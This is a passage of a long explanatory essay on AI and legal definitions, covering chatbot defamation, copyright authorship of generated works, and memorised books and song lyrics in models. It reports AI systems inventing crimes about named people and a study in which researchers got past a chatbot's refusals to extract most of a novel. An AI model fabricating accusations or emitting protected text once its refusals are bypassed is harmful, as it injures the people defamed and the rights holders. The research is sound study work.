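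Notifying the company sometimes gets a false statement corrected without a court ruling. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, sent OpenAI the formal letter that begins a defamation claim in Australia, over false statements by ChatGPT. He dropped the matter in February 2024 after OpenAI corrected them, according to the Federalist Society's *When AI Defames*. The Munich publishers had more trouble getting a correction. Google replied to their email by directing them to an online form, and eight days later a search still produced much the same accusations. Two weeks after that, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm, so Google could evidently correct the mistake.

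One weakness of a rule based on notice is that it can be hard to decide what a notice covers. Neither side gave Judge Adams the 2025 letters, so she did not know which statements they identified. If they complained only about the claim that Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot of January 2021, Google would have known that this claim was false, but not that its system would invent a shooting. A letter complaining that the system keeps inventing crimes about him would cover more, but it would be vaguer about what Google should do. One workable answer would be to treat the person as the subject of the notice. After one proven fabrication about someone's criminal record, the provider would have to stop the system from making any criminal accusation about that person that its sources do not support.

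Another weakness is that people can send false notices. A roofer who did face a fraud suit has an incentive to tell Google that he did not, and deletion is the easiest response to a doubtful complaint. In Munich, Google argued that it could not know whether the publishers had links to the other firms. The judges replied that it could at least compare the overview with its sources, and that comparison would have exposed this error at once. Because the publishers had complained twice, the judges left open whether the duty to check arises only after a complaint, but they refused to limit it to obvious violations. The check works well when a system retrieves pages and summarises them, but is less useful when a chatbot answers from its training alone, because there may be no page to compare.

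Companies can also dispute who received the notice. Google argued that Starbuck's letters had reached its lawyers but not the engineers responsible for the output. Judge Adams left this question for later, remarking that building and managing such tools is a team effort. A provider should not escape liability by separating the people who receive complaints from those who can fix the model, but there is a real risk that it will, because plaintiffs must trace malice to the responsible individuals.

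Even a perfect notice rule does not address harm done before notice. The rival roofer may have lost the job before learning that anyone had mentioned him.

### Fault in the design

Negligence can cover that earlier period for plaintiffs who are not public figures. The two White & Case lawyers who expected courts to focus on how a company designed or deployed its model were describing this kind of claim. Unlike strict product liability, a negligence claim requires the plaintiff to show carelessness.

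The Munich overview suggests that a careful design might check, before accusing a named company of fraud, that at least one source contains both the name and the accusation. The overview's lead source would have failed this check because it did not mention the publisher. The check takes little extra work when the system already has the sources. A plaintiff who showed that competitors ran such a check and the defendant did not would have the evidence that Walters lacked.

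Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry practice. A company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the standard by which a court would judge it, while smaller developers may struggle to meet that standard. Disputes over what counts as the industry, and whether a firm should have adopted a newer safeguard, also require experts and make lawsuits expensive. A filter strict enough to stop every false accusation would also harm the public by blocking some true ones, including warnings about roofers who do cheat people.

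Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, could test the negligence route. It alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Unlike Walters, the case involves a business that may not be a public figure, readers who apparently believed the report, and alleged financial losses. But a dispute over which court should hear the case has delayed consideration of these facts. Google moved it to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to return it to state court. That request was still pending when Haynes Boone described the case.

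A person or business that repeats an AI's accusation fits the old categories more easily. Someone who copies a chatbot's claim into a newsletter has chosen to publish it and could have checked it. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) expects that claims against such people could multiply even if suits against AI companies fail. It adds that nobody yet knows what counts as negligence or actual malice in repeating a chatbot's output. Surely the answer depends partly on how widely people know that chatbots invent things. Anyone who ignores the warnings that protected OpenAI from Walters will find it harder to claim to have been careful.

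The roofing firm falls between a publisher who repeats a claim and a provider who never saw it. Like the provider, it did not see the accusation in advance, but it used the agent for sales calls in which rivals were bound to come up, and it could have read the first few transcripts. A jury could reasonably find the firm negligent. The model's provider would have a stronger defence because it had received no complaint about this rival.

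### Errors that differ from one user to the next

Libel law deals with one statement at a time. A newspaper prints the same sentence in every copy, so the victim can show any copy to a judge. Google generates a new overview for each search, and LG Berlin II found that the answers are therefore not reliably repeatable.

This makes a false accusation hard for its victim to find. Suppose that 10,000 people a month ask a search engine about Hale Roofing, the imaginary company from the previous section, and that one answer in 200 mentions a fraud suit that never happened. About 50 people a month read the accusation. If Hale's owner runs the search 20 times and the answers vary independently, the owner has about a 90 percent chance (0.995^20) of never seeing it. The owner would need about 460 searches for a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Many victims will learn of the accusation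 only when a customer mentions it, and most customers who go elsewhere don't explain why.

The wording varies more than the substance, however. The Munich publishers' searches on 20 January, 26 January and 10 February produced different texts with largely the same accusations, because the system confused the same companies each time. A system that is right 99 times in 100 overall may be wrong about one company nearly every time, so its average accuracy is little help to a court in judging the risk to a particular person. Libel law fits repeated errors like these reasonably well, because the victim can reproduce them, report them and show afterwards that they persist.

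A court order is harder to write when the text keeps changing. Google told the Munich judges that its system had changed and the disputed text no longer appeared. They held that the risk of repetition remained, because Google had given no binding promise and nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the accusations again. LG München I therefore listed the accusations that Google may not repeat about these publishers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and did not limit the order to Germany. The order protects only these two companies, so any other firm that the system falsely calls fraudulent has to bring its own case.

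In the United States, that firm would often have to pay for the search for evidence too. The logs that show who received which answer belong to the provider, and a plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing them. A public figure with a large following can attract lawyers, but for a roofer who lost two jobs worth a few thousand dollars, a suit makes no financial sense even if the claim is good.

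Some changes would help without redefining publication or fault. A legislature could require providers to keep a record of accusations of crime against named people, let those people see what the system has generated about them, and answer complaints within a fixed time. The roofing firm could already check for such accusations by searching its call transcripts for its competitors' names.

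## "Author": who, if anyone, owns a generated work

Suppose the roofing firm's agent produces a sales pitch that wins so many customers that the firm prints it in a brochure, and a competitor copies the brochure. The firm can use copyright law to stop the competitor only if the pitch has an author. The Constitution lets Congress secure exclusive rights to "Authors", and the Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship", but the Act does not define "author". Judges worked out much of the word's meaning in a case about photography.

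### What a photographer contributes

In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony made a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph has no human author because a machine produces it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884) and defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) lists Sarony's contributions. Before taking the photograph, he posed Wilde, chose and arranged the costume and draperies, and evoked the expression he wanted.

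Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, explained in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) that copyright covers a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about matters such as pose, background and lighting.

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so anyone may paint an elephant at sunset as long as they don't copy another person's painting of one. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that a work needs only a slight amount of creativity to be protected, but that hard work cannot substitute for it.

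The distinction between ideas and expression also decides who the author is when one person carries out another's instructions. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a nonprofit organisation conceived a sculpture and hired an artist to make it. The artist was an author because he turned the idea into an object, and an appeals court thought that the organisation's detailed suggestions did not make it an author. The person giving the instructions is the author when the person carrying them out adds nothing. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man told a printer exactly how to combine and relabel some maps. He was the author because the printer's job was close to transcription.

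### Software as the named author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), his application named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture.

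Judge Patricia Millett upheld the refusal in the D.C. Circuit's *Stephen Thaler v. Shira Perlmutter* (2025). She reasoned that the rest of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are people. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. Thaler pointed out that a company can count as the author of what its employees write. The court answered that a human being must still have created such a work "in the first instance". The National Constitution Center's *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can't claim copyright authorship* notes that the court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

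On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

Most people would rather register a generated work in their own names than credit the software, but *Thaler* does not settle whether they can. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* explains that the judges did not consider whether Thaler became the author by making and using the machine, because he had not preserved that argument for appeal.

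### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office addressed this question in a January 2025 report, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make the user the author of the output.

The Office's main reason comes from the commissioning cases. A prompt conveys what the user wants, as a patron's instructions do, and the system works out how to express it. A user could be the author if the system merely transcribed, as the printer of the maps did, but the Office found that current systems do much more.

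To show the gap between a prompt and its output, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a "bespectacled cat in a robe" reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of terms about fog, lighting and focus. The picture had the cat, the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The system supplied the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, which the prompt did not mention, and an incongruous human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

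The experiment with identical prompts supports the Office less than it seems to, because some image generators return almost the same picture each time if the user fixes the "seed", the number that starts the process. But a user who fixes the seed still has not decided what the cat looks like. The Office recognised this when it wrote that the issue is human control rather than predictability.

The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author. It considered this "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. It did not consider choosing one picture to be authorship either. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not painted it.

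The Office said its conclusion could change if future systems give users enough control over the expression. It also warned that systems could instead reduce that control, since some already rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is testing the U.S. Copyright Office's position in court. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes his method. He entered prompts at least 624 times and received four images each time. He chose one, asked for variations, picked one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

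Allen starts from a premise the Office accepts, that an author may use a machine. He adds that the law requires very little creativity. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his remark that nobody could call the picture "garden variety", since it won a state art competition. The Office does not dispute the picture's creativity, but it denies that most of it was Allen's.

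The dispute is over whether prompting resembles what Sarony did in his studio. Allen told the Office that his prompts covered the subject, tone, colours, composition and style. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, made the general argument to the Office that a person who instructs a system in enough detail for the output to reflect their own conception should count as the author. The Office replies that "Renaissance art" names a style, and that thousands of different pictures fit it. Sarony chose and placed particular draperies, whereas Allen did not claim to have specified how many people would appear, what they would wear or where the light would fall.

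Allen also relies on repetition and selection. A National Law Review commentary questioned the Office's dice comparison because many artists experiment and keep the accidents they like. But a photographer who takes 624 shots and keeps one has chosen where to stand and when to press the shutter for each frame. Nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th.

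Allen's last premise is that a work can have an author even when chance helped shape it. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a federal appeals court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the result as his own work. Supporters of Allen's view also cite Jackson Pollock, who could not control exactly where his paint landed. The Copyright Office answers that the engraver's own hand made the slip, and that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement. Allen conceded that picking a shell from a beach may not make someone its owner.

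The Office's position is hardest to defend when generated images are compared with ordinary snapshots. Copyright covers a holiday photograph taken on a phone that sets the focus and exposure by itself, and a person who spent weeks on prompts has surely thought harder about the result. But copyright in a photograph can be narrow. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), an appeals court held that a photographer's rights in a picture of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders did not extend to their pose, their clothing or the church behind them. If a judge treated Allen the same way, Allen would own at most the features his own choices had fixed, and others could freely copy most of the picture.

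The Office had offered Allen something similar. An examiner found that his Photoshop edits added "new creative authorship" and said the Office would consider registering them if he disclaimed the rest. Allen wanted to register the whole image. The Office gave its final refusal in September 2023, and he sued a year later. Both sides have asked the judge, William Martínez, to decide the case without a trial. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

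Allen has made his case harder by refusing to disclose his prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. The judge reviews only the evidence that the Office had, so he can't compare the prompts with the picture. He must also decide how far to defer to the Office. Courts now interpret statutes for themselves, as the dispute over AI telephone calls showed, but the Office argues that it merely applied a settled definition of authorship to the facts, which judges review more leniently. The Office also says that even if Allen wins, the remedy is to reconsider his application, not to order registration of the picture.

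The ruling may also have little bearing on newer software. In a footnote, the Office sets aside image models released since early 2025 that let users edit a picture in plain English. Someone who asks such a system to make one dress red, move a lamp to the left and keep everything else the same is no longer leaving the result to chance. After fifty such changes, the user may have made most of the decisions that Sarony made. The Office's reasoning about control would then favour the user.

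### Beijing and London

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu used the picture online to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70. Li had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the technical parameters, and adjusted both until the picture satisfied him. The judges treated these steps as his intellectual contribution and the model as his tool.

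The Beijing judges agreed with the D.C. Circuit that an author must be human, but they differed from the U.S. Copyright Office over how much a human must do. Li also showed the court how particular words and settings changed the picture, evidence that Allen had withheld. A court in Zhangjiagang, however, later refused to protect a designer's images of a butterfly-shaped chair because she could not show that her own choices had shaped them.

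British law goes further and protects works that have no human author, which it calls "computer-generated". Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, enacted decades before today's chatbots, the author of such a work is the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made.

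The rule has two weaknesses. First, it does not clearly identify the owner, because the user who types a request and the company that built the model have both made necessary arrangements. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), a case about a pool video game, the High Court held that the programmer, not the player, was the author. Second, British courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, a test that a work with no human author can hardly pass. In December 2024 the British government consulted on whether to keep, amend or abolish the rule, and leaned towards abolition unless someone could show that it was beneficial. Section 9(3) remains law unless Parliament repeals it.

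### From a one-line prompt to a rewritten brochure

Suppose an employee of the roofing firm uses a chatbot to write the brochure. The table shows how the Copyright Office's approach applies to different amounts of human work.

| What the employee does | What US copyright covers |
|---|---|
| Types "write a friendly pitch for roof repairs after a hailstorm" | Nothing |
| Revises the prompt 80 times and picks the best result | Nothing in the pitch, though a creative enough prompt may have its own copyright |
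| Pastes in her own story about a leaking roof and asks for it in the third person | Her story, as far as it remains perceptible in the output |
| Selects eight generated paragraphs, puts them in order and adds her own captions | The captions, and the creative selection and arrangement |
| Rewrites most of the sentences | Her rewriting, but not the generated sentences she leaves alone |

On this approach, protection begins in the third row, where readers can perceive the employee's own expression in the result. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) compares this protection to that of a derivative work, such as a translation, and notes that it does not cover the generated elements on their own.

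The Office made this distinction in earlier decisions. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-drawn mask with roses into an image generator, and the Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the output. For Kashtanova's comic book "Zarya of the Dawn", the Office registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures but not the Midjourney images. But the Office refused to register "Suryast", in which software had applied the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's own photograph, because the applicant had too little control over the result.

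The firm would have a good copyright claim if the competitor copied the whole brochure in the fourth row, but none if it copied only one generated paragraph. Under Allen's theory, and probably the Beijing court's, protection could begin in the second row. British law might protect the pitch in the first row, although the firm and the chatbot's provider could disagree about which of them owned it. Many providers promise that users own their output, but they can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist.

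### Ownership and responsibility

Wording gives the clearest result of the three tests of fit. Under US law, a work that software makes alone has no "author", and the dispute is over how much a person must contribute for the work to have one.

Copyright exists to encourage people to create by letting them control copying. A model can generate work without that incentive, though a business might invest more in generated work if it could own the result. Some commenters told the Office that protection would produce more works for the public, while others feared that large amounts of generated material would discourage human creators. The Office concluded that nobody had made the case for extra protection. That seems right for the brochure, since the firm had reason to make it anyway, to attract customers.

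The reach test shows that authorship has little bearing on who is liable for harm. Copyright lets an owner stop copying, but it does not identify who must answer for what a work does to other people. The agent's false statement about the rival's fraud suit may have no author for copyright purposes, yet the homeowner still heard it and the rival can still sue. Neither defamation law nor Section 230 depends on who counts as an author under copyright law, so the firm should gain nothing in a defamation case by arguing that nobody wrote the sentence. Whether the pitch infringes somebody else's copyright is also separate from whether anyone owns it, because an ownerless text can still copy a protected one.

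### Code and documents written by agents

AI agents make the human-author rule more important for business because they can do long pieces of work on short instructions. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), an employee told a team of programmers what tasks a payroll program should perform and how it should sort data, but did none of the coding. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author. The program still had authors because the programmers were human, but it would probably have had none if an agent had written it on the same instructions.

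A company that replaces a programmer with an agent may therefore give up copyright in its code without noticing. US law treats the employer as the author of code that its employees write in their jobs. If an agent writes the code and an employee only reads and approves it, the Office's view of adoption suggests that the approval is not enough to establish authorship. The employee has a stronger claim if they rewrite functions or make creative choices about which modules to include and how to organise them. Correcting a few errors will usually add little.

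A lack of copyright matters less for secret code than for published code, because trade secret law protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential, regardless of who or what wrote it. Many open-source licences let anyone use a program on condition that they share their changes, and copyright makes that condition enforceable. A programmer who ignores the condition could argue that nobody owns the parts an AI agent wrote.

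Mixed code also creates a record-keeping problem. The Office requires applicants to disclose and exclude generated material that makes up more than a trivial part of a work. A brief statement is enough, but a company that knowingly omits it risks losing its registration, as a claimant did in *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023) after failing to exclude another person's work. Few companies can say years later which lines a person wrote. An agent's logs could show this if the company keeps the instructions and drafts as well as the finished code.

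For most documents, the lack of an author will matter very little. The roofing firm has no reason to stop people copying its invoices, its emails to suppliers or its agent's notes of a call. It needs those records to be accurate, which copyright does not ensure.

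## "Copy" and "sound recording": memorised works and imitated voices

The roofing firm's generated sales pitch may contain text that someone else owns, even if nobody owns the pitch as a whole. Suppose the model reproduced three paragraphs from another roofer's published guide. The firm infringes copyright by printing them in its brochure, even if nobody there has ever seen the guide. US law does not require a copier to know about the copying, though a court can lower the damages if the infringement was innocent. The agent's voice raises a related problem because it resembles a well-known actor's, but copyright law treats imitating a voice very differently from copying text.

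### What the Copyright Act means by a copy

Under US law, a copy must be a material object in which the work is fixed. A work is fixed when its embodiment is "sufficiently permanent or stable to permit it to be perceived" or reproduced for "more than transitory duration".

In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a cable company's system that passed television programmes through a memory buffer, which held each piece for no more than 1.2 seconds. The court held that this was too brief to count as fixation. An AI agent that recites a protected poem over the telephone therefore might not make a copy by speaking, but the firm using it makes one if it records the call.

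Objects that hold sounds have a separate name, "phonorecords", which covers both a vinyl disc and a telephone with a song stored on it. "Sound recordings" are works rather than objects, and Civic Source's *section 101* defines them as resulting from "the fixation of a series of musical, spoken, or other sounds". Film soundtracks are excluded because they belong to the film. A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recorded performance, often with different owners.

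These definitions assume that someone can point to an object and show that the work is in it.

### How a model can hold a book without a file

A language model stores weights, not documents, and it can't reproduce long passages from most of its training text word for word. When a model does reproduce a long passage, researchers call this memorisation. If the model gives each next word of a particular book a very high probability, running the model produces the book.

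In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 percent.

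That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model is very unlikely to repeat 50 tokens exactly by chance. Even if it gave every correct token a 90 percent probability, it would produce the whole passage only about one time in 200 (0.9^50). To produce it half the time, it would need an average probability of about 98.6 percent per token. As a check, the researchers tested books published after the models were trained. In one, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

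Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much three models could reproduce of that book and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, passages with a probability of 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
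|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the book | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The same study found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from the collection of nearly 200,000 books on which Meta had trained it. That average supports a company's claim that memorisation is rare, but it is almost no guide to how much of any one author's book the model has memorised. The researchers also had the model write out *Harry Potter*, starting from the first few words. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

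Anyone who downloads a model can control how it picks each word, but a company that runs its own chatbot can add filters and train the model to refuse. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such safeguards prevent the extraction of memorised books. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter* and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent, both without any attempt to bypass safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent after the researchers got around its refusals, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 percent. Most attempts on other books under copyright recovered 10 percent or less.

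The percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported their most successful runs. The providers have since replaced these models. The experiment does show that a filter can hide memorised text without removing it from the model.

### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model contains a copy of a song, its developer may infringe copyright every time it installs the model on another server, even if no user ever asks for the song. Courts in London and Munich gave different answers on whether models contain copies, within eight days of each other in November 2025.

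In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any had happened in Britain, and also dropped its copyright claim about the outputs. That left secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. According to IRIS Merlin, a media law database, Getty had to prove that someone had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was infringing.

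Under the British statute, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because making the model meant copying Getty's photographs. On that reading, the finished model did not need to contain any of them.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, as a downloaded model is, but held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy of the work. An older British case had found an infringing copy in a games console's memory chip, which held a pirated game, though only while someone was playing. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights, by contrast, "do not store an infringing copy" and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

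In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court was LG München I, which later held Google responsible for its AI Overview. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the judges found reproduction both in the model and in the text delivered to users. In their view, the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, and it was enough that people could perceive them indirectly, by using the chatbot. OpenAI had argued that the model held only statistical relationships learned from the training data as a whole. The judges thought it didn't matter that the lyrics existed only as probabilities, because simple prompts could retrieve them.

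The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on Stable Diffusion reproducing any photograph. A British judge who saw a model reproduce a whole novel could accept everything Mrs Justice Smith wrote about the meaning of "copy" and still find a copy. The law firm Simmons & Simmons similarly expects results to depend on the particular model, its training and how it generates outputs (*GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

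Critics think the Munich court went too far. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* objects that memorisation is not itself an act the law reserves to authors. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the judges stretched "reproduction" to cover an incidental effect of training and so weakened the EU's text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis.

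Wyczik's objection has force for a work that the model has merely learned from, but it is weaker for one that anyone can get back by asking. A compressed music file also contains no sounds, only numbers from which software rebuilds something very close to the original, and everyone accepts that it is a copy. A model differs in that its numbers are shared among millions of works, and it may reproduce a given work only some of the time. The sharing makes a remedy harder, because nobody can simply delete one song. The inconsistency should matter to fixation, because a passage that appears in one attempt out of a thousand is hardly embodied in a "stable" form. Llama's *Harry Potter*, by contrast, comes out the same every time if the software always uses the same settings.

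The US definition seems to cover that example, since a disk holding the weights is a material object and a machine can recover the book from it. Cooper and colleagues argue that such a model may at least be a derivative work, a category that includes translations and abridgements, though American courts had not been receptive to that argument. They add that if people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, Meta may have distributed *Harry Potter* a million times. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per infringed work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Even if the model does contain a copy, a developer would argue that the copy is fair use.

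Such a rule would also treat companies unequally for no good reason. A developer that published its weights would be distributing the memorised book, while one that kept the same weights on its own servers would not. In the Getty case, only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion had entered Britain, since the web version ran on servers abroad. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability could keep serving British users from servers abroad even if Getty won its appeal.

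*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 but refused Stability permission to challenge her trade mark ruling. Stability then had to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission. That court was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

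### Who makes the copy in an output?

An output that repeats a protected work is a copy under any of these views once somebody saves or prints it. It is harder to decide who made the copy. The provider will say that the user did, by asking for it.

American law gives that defence some support. In the cable case described above, customers could record programmes on the company's computers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording, not the company that owned the machine. But the customer had picked the programme. When the roofing firm's employee asks for a friendly sales pitch and receives another roofer's paragraphs, she did not choose the source or decide to copy it. Cooper and colleagues assign responsibility by how much effort it takes to get the protected text. The developer looks responsible if a simple request produces it, but someone who has to run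 hundreds of prompts looks more like the copier.

The Munich judges used a similar distinction in July 2026, when GEMA won most of a second case, against the music generator Suno. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's prompts named only the title, the lyrics and the musical style. Suno argued that GEMA was responsible as the user because the prompts were complex and designed to produce an infringement. Simmons & Simmons reports that the court called the prompts simple and open-ended and attributed the resemblance to the model's training data and architecture, which Suno controlled.

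GEMA had repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs that were most strikingly similar to the originals. Repeating a prompt does not make it more leading, so the court was entitled to rely on the results as proof that the songs were in the model. But the results are poor evidence of how often an ordinary user would hear the songs. A song that appears once in 176 attempts is rare for one person, but a million such requests would produce about 5,700 copies. A judge deciding on damages needs to know how many attempts failed as well as how many succeeded.

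The court barred Suno from keeping the six works in its model and from offering that model in Germany, and extended its order to training in the United States. A breach can bring a penalty of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Suno could still appeal. About two weeks after the judgment, it announced a licensing deal with BMG, a music rights company.

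Mrs Justice Smith also held the provider responsible under trade mark law for outputs. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with something like Getty's watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* explains that she attributed this limited infringement to Stability, which had ultimate control over the training data, rather than to the person who typed the prompt.

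US judges have begun to consider outputs that resemble a work without repeating it. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, refused to dismiss authors' claims about ChatGPT's outputs. He compared George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* with a ChatGPT summary of its plot and characters, and concluded that a jury could find them substantially similar, the American test for infringement. He did not decide whether the summary was fair use. The ruling goes further than memorisation, because a model can write such a summary without being able to reproduce a page of the novel. Many more cases are on the way, with eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November 2026 alone (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

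### Answers built from retrieved articles

A chatbot that searches the web can also copy a text its model has not memorised. It finds a page, adds the text to the model's input and writes an answer from it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the EU, is mainly about this method.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google in Budapest after the Gemini chatbot answered questions using the company's articles. The Hungarian judges asked the EU court to interpret the law. Press publishers in the EU have a right over online uses of their publications, separate from the journalists' copyright. Like Company claims Google violated this right by training Gemini and by answering users between June 2023 and May 2024.

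The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the advisory opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges on 3 November 2026. He thought the Court should decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of a publication. But he thought that retrieving and reusing articles to answer users can infringe the publishers' right in some circumstances.

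Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, writes that a chatbot may infringe press rights if its answer follows an article closely enough that readers can skip the original, or if the system takes the text from behind a paywall. The facts in an article remain free for anyone to report.

This approach suits how these systems work better than a search for stored copies does. The answer can be compared with one identified article, and the provider chose to retrieve it, so there is little doubt about who did the copying. It is harder to say when a summary replaces an article. Many readers want only the main facts, which nobody owns, so a publisher may lose a visitor even when the answer takes nothing the law protects. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) acknowledges that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of AI's consequences.

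He did discuss training at length in case it helped the judges, and concluded that it involves acts of reproduction, but he called some of these views provisional. The Court can follow his advice without deciding whether a trained model is itself a copy. It has not yet given its judgment and is not bound by his advice.

### Why a sound-alike does not infringe a recording

Copyright protects sound recordings more narrowly than books. Rewriting a novel in different words but keeping its scenes and characters can infringe its copyright. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, as printed by Justia, the owner's rights in a sound recording do not cover a recording made of "an independent fixation of other sounds", even if these imitate the original. Someone can therefore hire musicians to play a hit song exactly as the original band did without infringing the recording, though they need permission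 or a licence for the composition.

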